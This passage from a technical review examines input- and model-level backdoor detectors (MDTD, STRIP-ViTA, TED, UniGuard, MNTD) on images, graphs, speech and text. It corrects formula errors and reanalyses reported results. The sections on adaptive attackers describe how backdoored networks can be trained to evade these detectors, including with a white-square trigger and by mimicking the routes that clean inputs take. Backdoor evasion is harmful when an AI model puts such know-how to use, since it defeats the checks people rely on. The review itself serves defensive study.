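where erfc is the complementary error function, a standard way of writing the area in the tails of a Gaussian. Rajabi and colleagues chose γ = 15% for graphs and speech, which gives α ≈ 1.44. If the clean distances have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the detector accepts anything between 0.21 and 0.79. It flags the triggered input at 3.03. The weakly triggered input, at 0.61, passes.

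The rule also flags inputs unusually close to the boundary, although the premise gives no reason to suspect them. These inputs account for half of the permitted false alarms. A rule that flagged only large distances could use α ≈ 1.04 for the same 15% false-alarm rate, which would lower the cut-off in the example from 0.79 to 0.71.

The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful. The certified radii of clean CIFAR-10 images had a mean of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.046. Since a radius can't be negative, most must have been close to zero, with a few much larger. A Gaussian doesn't have that shape. If the distances MDTD measures are similarly skewed, the real false positive rate may be well above or below γ.

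A larger α widens the accepted range, so the detector flags fewer inputs, both clean and backdoored. Rajabi and colleagues state the reverse, that a small α lowers the detection rate and a large one causes more false alarms. They probably do so because they also use α for the tolerable false positive rate, for which the statement is correct. The mix-up could mislead someone who implements the method from the text. The paper gives α as 0.15 for graphs, and using that value as the multiplier would flag about 88% of clean inputs.

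A separate formula for users with 30 or fewer clean examples also looks wrong, because it contains the mean where one would expect the standard deviation. With 30 examples, a 15% target and a mean equal to the standard deviation, it gives α ≈ 0.27, which would flag about 79% of clean inputs. The published results don't depend on this formula, since every test used at least 100 clean examples.

### A sign error in the false-alarm bound

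Rajabi and colleagues also offer a proof that false alarms cannot exceed a certain rate. They start from the idea that a clean input should have roughly the same distance as the calibration example it most resembles. For a sufficiently smooth network, they show that the two distances differ by at most a quantity ζ, which grows as the two inputs become less alike. Their bound on the false positive rate is

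exp( −(ζ + ασ)² / 2σ² )

This cannot be right as a worst case, because it implies that false alarms become rarer as new inputs become less like the calibration examples. In the worst case, the new input's distance is larger than its neighbour's by the full ζ. The neighbour then needs to lie only ασ − ζ above the mean for the new input to cross the threshold, and the bound becomes

exp( −(ασ − ζ)² / 2σ² )

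provided that ζ is smaller than ασ. With α = 1.44 and ζ equal to half a standard deviation, the published formula gives 15% and the corrected one gives 64%. Asokraj has the same plus sign, with an additional factor of two in front.

Both formulas are loose. The exact share of a Gaussian above the upper threshold is 7.5% when ζ is zero, and it rises to 17% when every distance shifts upwards by half a standard deviation. The experimental results don't depend on either formula, because they are direct counts of false alarms. A user who wanted a guarantee would first have to estimate ζ for their network, and even then the corrected bound would be of little use.

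### Results on images

The image tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), and collections of traffic signs, Google Street View house numbers and 102 kinds of flower. Rajabi and colleagues combined each collection with six triggers. Three are conspicuous objects (a coffee mug, a multicoloured square and a coloured watermark). The others are the white square, a Hello Kitty picture blended into the background, and an "invisible" pattern whose size the attacker keeps small. The clean images for calibration came from the training set.

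The table shows the percentage of triggered images that the iterative version detected. For each collection, the last row gives the range of false positive rates across the six networks.

| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | House numbers | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Multicoloured square | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Watermark | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
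| Blended picture | 100 | 97.2 | 78.9 | 88.8 | 82.6 |
| Invisible pattern | 99.9 | 95.4 | 66.1 | 90.7 | 58.9 |
| White square | 92.8 | 70.9 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 4.4 |
| Clean images flagged | 3–6 | 13–17 | 9–19 | 10–17 | 13–15 |

On average, the detector caught 90% of triggered images and flagged 12% of clean ones. It caught nearly all the images with conspicuous triggers but failed on flowers marked with a white square. In that test, it flagged 13.2% of clean flowers, three times the rate for triggered ones. Loosening the threshold did not help much.

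Rajabi and colleagues suggest that the white square is harder to distinguish because the collection contains white flowers. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the invisible pattern also did well against the detector. In their results for all five collections, the trigger that the iterative version caught least often also had the lowest attack success rate. This was the invisible pattern on traffic signs and the white square on the other four. A trigger that sometimes fails to change the network's answer probably only just changes it when it works, which leaves the input close to the boundary. Failed attacks can't account for the misses, because the white square still worked on 89.6% of the flowers.

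This weakens the case for a general detector. The white square is the simplest trigger in the literature, yet in these tests it was usually harder to detect than a coffee mug. The method seems to depend less on whether a person would notice the trigger than on how firmly the network has learned it.

The one-step version of the search had a similar detection rate on most tests but raised many more false alarms, up to 39% on traffic signs and 45% on house numbers. HopSkipJump, which needs no access to the weights, did nearly as well as the iterative version in most cases, but with the invisible pattern it caught only 6.7% of triggered traffic signs and 1.3% of triggered flowers. It caught 35% of the white squares on flowers, so the near-total failure on that test was partly due to poor distance measurement.

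### The frequency detector and other rivals

Rajabi and colleagues compared MDTD with four other detectors in 30 tests, using their own version of the F1 score. MDTD scored highest in 20 tests when the best of its three versions is counted each time. The iterative version alone scored highest in 17 and tied in one. These results are less one-sided than the paper's claim that MDTD scored highest in almost all cases.

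A detector that examines image frequencies came first in nine of the ten tests that no version of MDTD won. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) introduced the method, which uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite an image as a sum of cosine waves. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a trigger with sharp edges or a fine pattern may stand out at high ones. A classifier then learns to separate clean images from those with triggers. In this comparison, the researchers trained it on the complete training set, plus copies to which they had added the white square and random noise.

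On house numbers, the frequency detector caught over 99.9% of triggered images for all six triggers, and flagged only 0.21% of clean ones. MDTD's iterative version flagged between 10% and 17%. Asokraj attributes the difference to the small number of colours in each house-number image, which makes their frequencies easy to separate. The same detector flagged 45% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and every single clean image on flowers. (Both accounts of the experiments nevertheless list the flowers among its successes.)

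The frequency detector's false positive rate on each collection was the same for all six triggers, because the method examines only the image, not the network. It would therefore flag a white square even if the network had no backdoor and the square had no effect on its output. MDTD has the advantage here, since such a square shouldn't move an input away from the decision boundary. But the frequency detector would work much better for a user who is classifying house numbers and has a full training set.

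Two of the other methods compared with MDTD, spectral signatures and activation clustering, were at a disadvantage because they are meant for cleaning training sets. In most of these tests, the true and false positive rates of spectral signatures add up to 150%, as they would if the method had to flag three quarters of a batch with equal numbers of clean and triggered images. Even a perfect ranking would then flag half of the clean images. Activation clustering flagged up to 99% of clean images. Outperforming these two methods is therefore weak evidence that MDTD works well. STRIP, the remaining method, works on single inputs as MDTD does, and had the best score once, on flowers with the invisible pattern.

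### Results on graphs

The graph tests used four datasets and one attack, GTA, which trains a second network to design a subgraph trigger and its node features. AIDS contains 2,000 molecules in three classes of antiviral activity. WinMal contains 1,361 Windows programs, each represented as a graph showing which functions call which, and the task is to recognise malware. Toxicant contains 10,000 compounds labelled toxic or non-toxic, and COLLAB contains 5,000 networks of collaborating physicists from three fields. The figures are percentages of triggered graphs caught, with false positives in brackets.

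| Collection | One-step method | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 84.1 (14.5) | 96.3 (12.9) |
| WinMal | 96.0 (10.5) | 100 (7.9) |
| Toxicant | 25.1 (16.2) | 100 (12.8) |
| COLLAB | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |

The iterative method's results on graphs are better than those on images. But on Toxicant, switching to the one-step method cut the detection rate from 100% to 25%, with the same network and trigger. The triggered graphs were farther from the boundary, but the one-step measurement was too crude to show it. A single straight step may badly overshoot for some clean graphs, which would widen the spread of clean distances and raise the threshold.

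Differences in graph size may add to the problem. The one-step method changes every value by ε, so the length of the change is ε times the square root of the number of values (assuming no gradient is exactly zero). A graph with four times as many nodes therefore moves twice as far for the same ε, so a large clean graph could look suspicious because of its size alone. Images that are all 32 by 32 pixels don't have this problem.

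Asokraj reports that on COLLAB neither method could find any change that gave a triggered graph another label, so the perfect score came from treating a failed search as a very large distance. This is reasonable as long as the search succeeds on clean graphs, and the absence of false alarms suggests that it did. The WinMal figures may come from a small test. They are consistent with as few as 38 clean graphs, with four false alarms for one method and three for the other. In that case, one more or one fewer false alarm would shift the rate by 2.6 percentage points.

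A more serious limitation is that the search changes only the node features, so it may miss a trigger made only of edges. Rajabi and colleagues assume that the trigger shows up in the features, which is true of GTA because that attack alters them. Nobody has tested MDTD on triggers that only rewire edges, such as the random subgraph that Zhang and colleagues used.

The detector also has no version for users who can see only a graph network's outputs. HopSkipJump works on images, and the one comparable graph method that Rajabi and colleagues knew of adds and removes nodes and edges, so it doesn't fit a detector that measures changes to features. They call the adaptation a nontrivial open problem.

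### Results on speech

The speech tests used one-second recordings of ten spoken commands, with 30,769 for training and 4,074 for testing. The network was a long short-term memory network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, and its input was a spectrogram. Rajabi and colleagues tried two triggers, the noise burst that replaces part of the recording and the faint noise mixed into it. They calibrated the detector on 500 clean recordings and tested it on another 500 clean recordings and 500 with a trigger.

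On speech, the F1 score was 0.80 or 0.81 for both triggers and both search methods, with false positive rates between 20.4% and 22.4%. The detection rate isn't reported, but the other two figures imply that it was about 82%. The detector did worse on speech than on most of the images and all the graphs, at least with the iterative method. The threshold was supposed to give a false positive rate of 15%, so the actual rates were five to seven points too high. Chance could explain a point or two of that excess, but probably not all of it. The new recordings may have differed from the calibration set, or the distances may not have been Gaussian.

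The tests can't establish that backdoors are easiest to detect in graphs and hardest in speech, because the triggers differed as well as the data. The graph attack optimised its trigger, while both speech triggers were fixed noise. Rajabi and colleagues also ran no other detector on graphs or speech, so we can't tell whether MDTD's 82% is poor or about as good as any detector could do on these recordings. Alternatives existed for both. They cite a 2022 method for graphs by Jiang and Li that flags an input if an explainability score passes a threshold, and they could have tried STRIP on speech by adding two recordings together.

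### How many alarms are real

All these tests used large numbers of triggered inputs, often as many as clean ones. A voice-controlled device might never receive one. Suppose that one recording in 1,000 contains a trigger, and take the speech results of 82% detection and 20.4% false positives. Among 100,000 recordings, 100 have a trigger and the detector flags 82 of them. It also flags about 20,380 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is

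82 / (82 + 20,380) ≈ 0.4%

or one alarm in 250. In the test itself, where half the recordings had a trigger, four alarms in five were real.

The image results are only slightly better. The iterative version did best on CIFAR-100 with the watermark, catching every triggered image and flagging 3.2% of clean ones. If one image in 1,000 had a trigger, 3% of those alarms would be real. The frequency detector had a 0.21% false-positive rate on house numbers, so about a third of its alarms would be real at the same trigger rate.

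Rajabi and colleagues intend users to discard the inputs that MDTD flags. A user of the speech system would then have to repeat one command in five. If a person checked every flagged recording instead, they would listen to about 249 ordinary recordings for each one containing a trigger. Either might be acceptable where inputs are few and a single successful attack would be disastrous, but not in a household device.

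A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the Gaussian formula gives α ≈ 3.29. How many more triggers the detector would miss depends on how far out they lie, which is unknown for speech. The calibration would also become fragile, because at most one of 500 clean examples would be expected to fall beyond such a threshold, so the threshold's position would depend almost entirely on the Gaussian assumption.

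Pichler and colleagues' complaint about results that cover only backdoored models also applies to the image tests. Rajabi and colleagues trained a clean network on each collection but don't report false positive rates for those networks.

### Attackers who know the detector

About 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed consider an adaptive attacker, one who knows the detector and trains the network to evade it. Rajabi and colleagues tested such attackers on all three kinds of data. They conclude that evasion makes the network useless to the attacker, and some of their results support this. On CIFAR-10, the detector scored between 0.77 and 0.93, depending on the trigger. The strongest attack of one kind lowered these scores to between 0.42 and 0.85, but it also cut the network's accuracy from about 81% to 40% or less, which any user would notice. On the AIDS graphs, accuracy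 fell to 48%, while the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

Other results are less reassuring. A milder attack on CIFAR-10 lowered the score for the blended picture from 0.91 to 0.74 while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point. On speech, the score for the replacement noise fell from 0.80 to 0.69, while accuracy stayed at about 94% and the trigger still worked 99.8% of the time. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that recordings vary so widely in their values that small alterations have little effect on accuracy. They tried only one strength of attack on speech, so an attacker might be able to lower the score further without reducing accuracy or weakening the trigger. The score for the faint noise did not fall.

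The largest drop came from a different attack on CIFAR-10, the white square, where the score fell from 0.77 to 0.16. Accuracy remained at 80%, and the attack success rate fell from 97% to 71%. Rajabi and colleagues think this lower success rate makes the attack impractical, but an attacker presumably cares about how many triggered images both fool the network and escape detection. Before the adaptation, the detector missed 29% of triggered images, so at most 29% did both. A score of 0.16 implies that it caught only about 9% afterwards (if false positives stayed anywhere near 15%), so at least 62% did both, more than twice the earlier share.

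The same attack was much less effective with the other five triggers. Their scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.93, and their success rates fell to between 75% and 85%. The white square was already the trigger MDTD caught least often on CIFAR-10, so an attacker who can choose the trigger has an obvious reason to try it first.

Rajabi and colleagues add that a user could measure the clean distances again on the altered network, and that the detector would then work as before. Remeasuring would help if the clean inputs had moved and the threshold was out of date, but it would help less if the triggered inputs had moved in among the clean ones, because no threshold could then separate them. Rajabi and colleagues give no separate scores for a recalibrated detector.

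### Support from other studies

No independent test of MDTD seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026, and the review by Abad and colleagues does not include it. Two studies of images give its premise some independent support. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), a paper on training clean models from poisoned data, found that most images with a white square or a blended trigger keep their label under perturbations designed to change it. *Model X-ray* (2024) mapped a network's decision regions in two dimensions and found that triggered images sit in larger regions than clean ones. For graphs and speech, the evidence that MDTD works is still limited to one graph attack and two kinds of noise.

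## Checking inputs across images, text and speech

Four years before MDTD, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) extended STRIP, the input-mixing detector, to text and sound in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, and tested it on speech as well as images. The new version, STRIP-ViTA (for vision, text and audio), relies on the survival premise that a triggered input keeps its label under heavy disturbance.

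### How STRIP scores an input

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain the original image version with a handwritten 8. They trained a network to classify any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. When they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, the network's predictions varied. When they added the square to the 8 and repeated the blends, it predicted 7 every time.

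The detector takes four steps for each input:

1. It makes N copies of the input (100 in most of the tests).
2. It disturbs every copy heavily, each in a different way.
3. It runs the copies through the network and computes the entropy of each prediction, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.
4. It averages the entropies and flags the input if the average is below a threshold.

If y_i is the probability that the network gives to class i for the nth copy, the entropy of that copy in bits is

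H_n = −Σ y_i · log₂ y_i

and the input's score is the average of H_1 to H_N.

If a network with ten classes gives one class 99% and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, the entropy is about 0.11 bits. If it divides its prediction evenly between four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. A triggered input whose copies all get 99% for the target class therefore scores about 0.11. A clean input scores about 1.06 if half of its copies get 99% for one class and each of the others gets a prediction divided evenly between four classes.

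The formula measures only how confident the network is about each copy, although Gao and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how much the predicted class varies from copy to copy. If the network were 99% confident that the four blended 8s were a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the score would still be 0.11 and the detector would flag a clean digit. Averaging the four predictions before taking the entropy would give about 2.1 bits, and the detector would not flag the digit.

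The method works because the network's predictions are usually uncertain when two pictures are blended. They are less uncertain for handwritten digits, with an average entropy of about 0.2 bits for clean digits compared with roughly 1 bit for the photographs in CIFAR-10. Digits were also the only images on which STRIP missed any triggers in the main tests of the original version.

The user needs only clean inputs to set the threshold. With 2,000 of them and a tolerable false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 20th-lowest score. In the multi-domain tests, Gao and colleagues set the threshold on the same clean inputs they used for testing. The false positive rates therefore match the chosen rates by construction, and the tests don't measure how well a threshold would hold for new inputs.

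### Three ways to disturb an input

A classifier outputs a list of probabilities whether its input is a picture or a sentence, so Gao and colleagues reused the entropy calculation unchanged, but they had to redesign how they disturbed the input.

For images, the method still blends the input with another picture, which doesn't have to resemble the network's training data. Traffic signs worked as disturbances for CIFAR-10 photographs, and photographs worked for traffic signs. For sound, the method adds another recording to the one under inspection.

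Words can't be blended, so for text the method replaces 70% of the words, at random positions, with words from another text. It chooses the replacements by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in others. Such words carry more of a text's meaning than "the" or "and", which makes the disturbance stronger.

Gao and colleagues say that the method works as long as the trigger survives, but replacing 70% of the words destroys most of a long trigger. Their trigger for film reviews was seven unrelated words, including "jerky" and "radiant", at fixed positions in a review of 100 words. On average, about two of the seven remain in each copy. Detection must therefore depend on the network responding to fragments of the trigger. This may be why they found longer text triggers easier to detect, since a one-word trigger would be missing from 70% of the copies.

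Film reviews caused a further problem because they have only two classes, positive and negative. Half of the texts that supply replacement words belong to the class the network predicted, so their words reinforce the prediction. Gao and colleagues therefore took replacement words only from the opposite class. At a 3% false positive rate, this reduced the share of triggered reviews that the detector missed from 10.3% to 2.05%.

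### Results on 28 backdoored networks

Gao and colleagues tested the method on 28 backdoored networks. More than half of these classified consumer complaints, and most of those had triggers of one to 15 words. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs that the detector missed in the main tests. The speech figures leave out triggers that failed to change the network's output.

| Data | Network | Missed at 3% false positives | Missed at 1% |
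|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and traffic signs | Four image networks | 0 | 0 |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 2.05 | 7.1 |
| Consumer complaints | LSTM | 3.5 | 19.6 |
| Consumer complaints | Convolutional | 0.15 | 6.1 |
| Spoken digits | Convolutional, on the sound wave | 3.55 | 5.35 |
| Spoken digits | Convolutional, on spectrograms | 5.45 | 7.75 |

The paper's summary gives an average miss rate of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio. The averages over all the networks in the table are higher, at 1.9% and 4.5%. The text results depend heavily on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, nearly a fifth of the triggered texts for one complaint classifier went undetected.

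For the network that worked on sound waves, the miss rate was 5.30% before Gao and colleagues excluded the triggers that had failed. Excluding them is reasonable, because a trigger that leaves the answer unchanged does no harm. But the score also separates clean from triggered speech by only a small margin. About 3% of clean recordings scored below 0.066 bits, which means the network was typically more than 99% confident even after the detector had added another word. Perhaps a loud word in the recording sometimes drowned out the added one.

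On speech, STRIP-ViTA caught about 95% of triggered recordings with 3% false positives, while the later MDTD caught about 82% with more than 20% false positives. The tests used different words, networks and triggers, and STRIP-ViTA's main trigger was background noise that lasted the whole one-second recording. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that detectors can do better than 82% on short spoken commands.

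STRIP's perfect image scores came from tests with fixed triggers, and it did less well in later image tests by Rajabi and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. The gap between clean and triggered images can be narrow even when the detection score is perfect. When Gao and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty picture over whole photographs, the lowest entropy for a clean image was 0.0035 bits and the highest for a triggered image was 0.0024 bits.

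### Weak triggers and short triggers

STRIP-ViTA did worse on a network that Gao and colleagues had not trained themselves. The network came from the Neural Cleanse researchers, and its trigger was a white square of two by two pixels. At a 3% false positive rate, STRIP-ViTA missed 7.30% of the triggered images. The trigger worked on 97.44% of images, compared with 100% in the other image networks. Even if STRIP-ViTA missed every image on which the trigger failed, nearly 5% of the triggered images both activated the backdoor and went undetected.

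Gao and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks are easier to detect. They found the same pattern when they varied the length of the noise in the speech recordings. Noise lasting 300 or 1,000 milliseconds was easier to detect than noise lasting 500 or 700, so length alone didn't determine the result. The two triggers that were easier to detect also had higher attack success rates (96.5% and 98.4%) than the other two (95.3% and 95.9%). But these differences are small, and the noise also began at different points in the recording, so the test supports the conclusion only modestly.

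In another speech test, they trained one network to respond to two noises, one in each half of the recording, each with a different target class. STRIP-ViTA missed 3.65% of the recordings with the first noise and 2.45% of those with the second, again with a false positive rate of 3%.

Making copies adds time, but a network can process them together, which limits the delay. Checking a spoken digit with ten copies took 2.56 milliseconds, compared with 1.58 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction. Checking a film review with 20 copies took about four times as long as an ordinary prediction. The accuracy figures for speech and text come from tests with 100 copies, so these faster settings may not be as accurate.

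### A trigger split between an image and a question

A visual question answering network takes a picture and a question about it and chooses an answer. In *TIJO*, Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) tested STRIP-ViTA on such networks with a two-part trigger, which works only when a patch is in the picture and a certain word is in the question.

The detector blended each picture with another and replaced some words in the question. The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs it missed.

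| False positive rate | 30% of words replaced | 50% replaced | 70% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.7 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| 5% | 80.5 | 74.1 | 86.9 |
| 10% | 67.0 | 64.6 | 77.1 |

At a 10% false positive rate, flagging inputs at random would miss 90% of the triggered ones, so the method picked up some signal, but too little to be a useful defense. Replacing 70% of the words removes the trigger word from most copies, and the backdoor then stays inactive even if the patch survives. Replacing fewer words preserves the trigger more often but leaves more of each clean question intact, which makes clean inputs harder to tell apart from triggered ones, and no tested setting avoided both problems.

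Sur and colleagues did not run STRIP-ViTA on similar networks with ordinary, one-part triggers, so some of the failure may come from the task rather than from splitting the trigger. A short question contains far fewer words than a film review, and losing one may matter more.

Here, "multi-domain" means that Gao and colleagues tested the detector on images, text and sound, using networks that each took only one kind of input. The detector may still fail on a network that takes several kinds at once.

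### Following an input from layer to layer

An attacker can also defeat STRIP with images alone. In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a backdoor that works only on images from one source class and needs a new trigger for each image. During training, they taught the network to ignore a trigger made for a different image.

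STRIP caught at most 0.5% of these triggered images on any of three image collections, while flagging about 6% of clean ones. Blending weakens a source-specific trigger, and here it also combined the trigger with content the trigger wasn't made for. Blending only with images from the source class did not help. Gao and colleagues had already named class-specific triggers as an open problem.

Mo and colleagues' own detector, TED, examines how an input's neighbours change from layer to layer. The user first stores the network's internal outputs for a small set of clean examples. For a new input, TED ranks the stored examples at each layer by their closeness to the input and records the rank of the nearest one from the class the network predicts.

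Suppose a network labels two images as "frog": a real frog and a bird with the backdoor trigger added. At four successive layers, the nearest stored frog might rank 3rd, 1st, 1st and 1st among the real frog's neighbours. For the bird, the ranks might be 40th, 60th, 25th and 1st, because the bird stays closer to other birds until the last layers. TED learns the typical lists of ranks for clean inputs and flags inputs whose lists are unusual. It uses ranks because distances in layers of different sizes aren't comparable.

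TED relies on a weaker form of the separation premise, in which clean and triggered inputs may have similar representations at the end of the network, provided that their representations differ in earlier layers. It caught every triggered image in the three datasets, with false positive rates of about 5% on ordinary clean images. Mo and colleagues tested it on images and text, but not on audio or graphs.

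Two later papers address weaknesses in TED. *TED-LaST* (2025) strengthens it against attackers who train the network to distort the neighbour relations, and *TED++* (2025) adapts the ranking for users with very few clean examples.

### UniGuard

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!*, apply the idea of different routes to images, text and audio. Their detector, UniGuard, treats the outputs of successive layers as a time series, as if each layer were a moment at which someone took a measurement. It aims to detect adversarial examples as well as triggers, and works as follows:

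1. It compresses each layer's output into a vector of the same length, 400 numbers in the image tests.
2. It feeds these vectors, in order, into an LSTM that has learned to compress and rebuild such sequences, and keeps the compressed version of 60 numbers.
3. It applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites those numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
4. It passes the result to a one-class detector, which has learned to enclose clean inputs in a small sphere and flags anything outside it.

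UniGuard doesn't depend on pixels or words. The user must train its components again for each network, but doesn't need triggered examples. It doesn't need a predicted label either, so it also works on networks that output a number. Fu and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces, but to output 50 when a photograph contained a white square. UniGuard detected 99.95% of the photographs with the square.

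The next table shows its results on classifiers when Fu and colleagues set the false positive rate to 1%.

| Data | Trigger | Caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | White square | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-specific, invisible (ISSBA) | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended picture | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mo and colleagues' class-specific trigger | 99.0 |
| Spoken digits | One-second cough at the start | 99.5 |
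| Film reviews | The word "do" at the start | 97.9 |

On images, the false positive rates were between 0.6% and 1.04%, close to the target. Based on the speech results, if one recording in 1,000 contained a trigger, about one in 11 of UniGuard's alarms would be real, compared with one in 33 for STRIP-ViTA and one in 250 for MDTD.

There is much less evidence outside images than the table may suggest. The tests of UniGuard covered five varied attacks on images but only one on speech and one on text, both with fixed triggers. The speech trigger was a one-second cough, which is very large because a spoken digit usually takes less than a second to say. The speech result therefore doesn't show how well UniGuard would detect triggers such as faint noise or a converted voice.

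Fu and colleagues tested UniGuard with parts removed. Without the LSTM, it caught only 1.8% of the images with Mo and colleagues' trigger, so collecting outputs from every layer wasn't enough alone. Without the Fourier transform, it still caught 99.1%, but the false positive rate rose to about 4%. The rate rose to the same level with the full method when the one-class detector was trained on only 100 clean images.

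### UniGuard against TED and an informed attacker

Fu and colleagues also ran TED on their five image attacks. It did nearly as well as UniGuard on the white square, the warping and the class-specific trigger, but its reported detection accuracy was 55.7% on the invisible trigger and 49.2% on the blended picture. Allowing 5% false positives raised these figures only to 59.7% and 52.0%.

TED did much worse than UniGuard on these two triggers, but its scores of close to 50% can be read in two ways. Fu and colleagues define detection accuracy as the share of triggered inputs that a detector catches, which would mean TED caught about half. If accuracy instead means the share of correct decisions on an equal mix of clean and triggered images, a detector that catches almost nothing would also score about 50%. UniGuard's designers ran the comparison using TED's published code.

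An attacker who knows about UniGuard can try to make triggered inputs follow the same route as clean ones. Fu and colleagues tested this by training the network to bring the LSTM's output for each triggered image close to its output for the clean version. With the false positive rate set to 5%, UniGuard then caught 89.4% of triggered images, down from 99.6%, and the actual false positive rate rose to 8.3%. The network lost only about one percentage point of accuracy, and the trigger worked about as well as before.

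This attacker had access to the defender's exact LSTM. When the attacker had to train a substitute with a different output size, UniGuard caught 91.4%. Keeping the detector secret therefore gave little extra protection. Fu and colleagues ran these tests only on images, so UniGuard's resistance to an informed attacker on speech or text is unknown.

### Newer detectors and graphs

Several newer detectors each focus on one type of model. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) checks the inputs to models that generate images from text, and *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) deals with models that learn to match images with captions. Wang and colleagues superimpose sounds on a recording, as STRIP-ViTA does, but designed their detector only for speech.

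Neither these detectors nor STRIP-ViTA and UniGuard cover graphs, so MDTD appears to be the only input-level detector tested on both graphs and other kinds of data. STRIP is hard to extend to graphs because there is no natural way to blend two of them.

UniGuard should be easier to adapt. A defender could pool a graph network's node vectors into one vector after each round of message passing. UniGuard could then process the resulting sequence in the same way as the layers of an image network. Many graph networks use only a few rounds, though, so the sequence would be short. When Fu and colleagues used only five evenly spaced layers of a 20-layer image network, UniGuard still caught 99.3% of triggered images, but its false positive rate rose to 3.8%.

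## Checking whole models across kinds of data

MDTD, STRIP-ViTA and UniGuard check inputs, while Neural Cleanse and Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) check whole models. Neural Cleanse relies on the shortcut premise. Xu and colleagues avoid choosing such a premise by training MNTD to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, using about two thousand examples of each.

### Learning from shadow models

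No defender has thousands of real backdoored networks, so the defender makes them. Xu and colleagues call these networks shadow models. They perform the same task as the suspect network, but the defender trains them and therefore knows which ones have backdoors. The procedure is as follows:

1. The defender trains 2,048 clean shadow models on a small set of clean data, each from a different random starting point.
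2. The defender trains 2,048 backdoored shadow models on the same data, with a new random attack for each.
3. The defender feeds the same ten inputs, called queries, to every shadow model and joins each model's ten outputs into one list. For a task with ten classes, the list has 100 numbers.
4. A small two-layer network, the meta-classifier, learns to predict from this list whether the model has a backdoor.
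5. The defender sends the ten queries to the suspect network and gives its outputs to the meta-classifier.

The queries start as random noise, and training improves them together with the meta-classifier. It minimises

Σ L( META(R_i(X); θ), b_i )

over both the queries X and the meta-classifier's weights θ. R_i(X) is the list of outputs from shadow model i, b_i records whether that model has a backdoor, and L measures the error of the prediction. Every step from query to prediction is differentiable, so the gradient shows how to change each query to make the two groups easier to separate. In the worst case, leaving the queries as noise cost about 30 percentage points of accuracy, by the measure explained below.

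This tuning requires the shadow models' weights, which the defender has. The defender normally needs only output probabilities from the suspect network.

### One trigger formula for several kinds of data

Each random attack follows one formula:

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, and α is its transparency. If α = 0, the pattern replaces that part of the input. If m is 1 everywhere and α = 0.9, the pattern covers the whole input faintly, so an input value of 0.5 under a pattern value of 1 becomes 0.55. The defender also picks the target class at random and poisons between 5% and 50% of the training data.

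What changes from one kind of data to another is mainly where the mask can go.

| Data | Task | Size of a local trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10 | Ten classes each | A square of 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels |
| Speech | Ten spoken commands | 0.05 to 0.2 seconds |
| Electricity meter readings | Home or business | One to five hours |
| Film reviews | Positive or negative | One or two words |

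The two noise triggers that Rajabi and colleagues later used on speech also fit this formula, with their a equal to 1 − α. They used the same selection of recordings and the same type of network.

MNTD needs more adjustment for text. The attack only inserts a phrase. Because a query made of words can't be tuned in small steps, Xu and colleagues tune the vectors that a text network computes from its input words, and feed them in just after the stage that computes them. The defender needs access to the inside of the suspect network to do this, which MNTD doesn't require for the other kinds of data.

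### MNTD against four other detectors

In the main tests, the attacker trained on half of each training set, and the defender had 2% of the full set. For CIFAR-10, this gave the defender 1,000 images, and the clean shadow models classified 39% of test images correctly, compared with 61% for the attacker's clean networks. The shadow models can be poor classifiers as long as they differ from one another in the same way as the real networks do.

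Xu and colleagues score the detectors by AUC (another name for AUROC), which here measures how well a detector separates backdoored networks from clean ones, rather than triggered inputs from clean ones. The scores are percentages, so 50 is equivalent to guessing. Each test used 256 backdoored and 256 clean networks. A dash means the method could not be applied.

| Data and trigger | MNTD | MNTD, clean examples only | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
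|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, inserted | 99.8 | 61.6 | 92.4 | 85.1 | 73.3 | 56.1 |
| Digits, blended | 100.0 | ≤50 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 78.6 | ≤50 |
| CIFAR-10, inserted | 92.0 | 64.0 | 53.7 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 95.5 | 73.8 | 57.2 | 81.5 | 74.6 | 58.6 |
| Speech, inserted | 99.9 | 87.5 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 79.7 | ≤50 |
| Speech, blended | 99.8 | 85.9 | 96.7 | 85.9 | 82.9 | ≤50 |
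| Meter readings, inserted | 98.1 | 94.4 | – | ≤50 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
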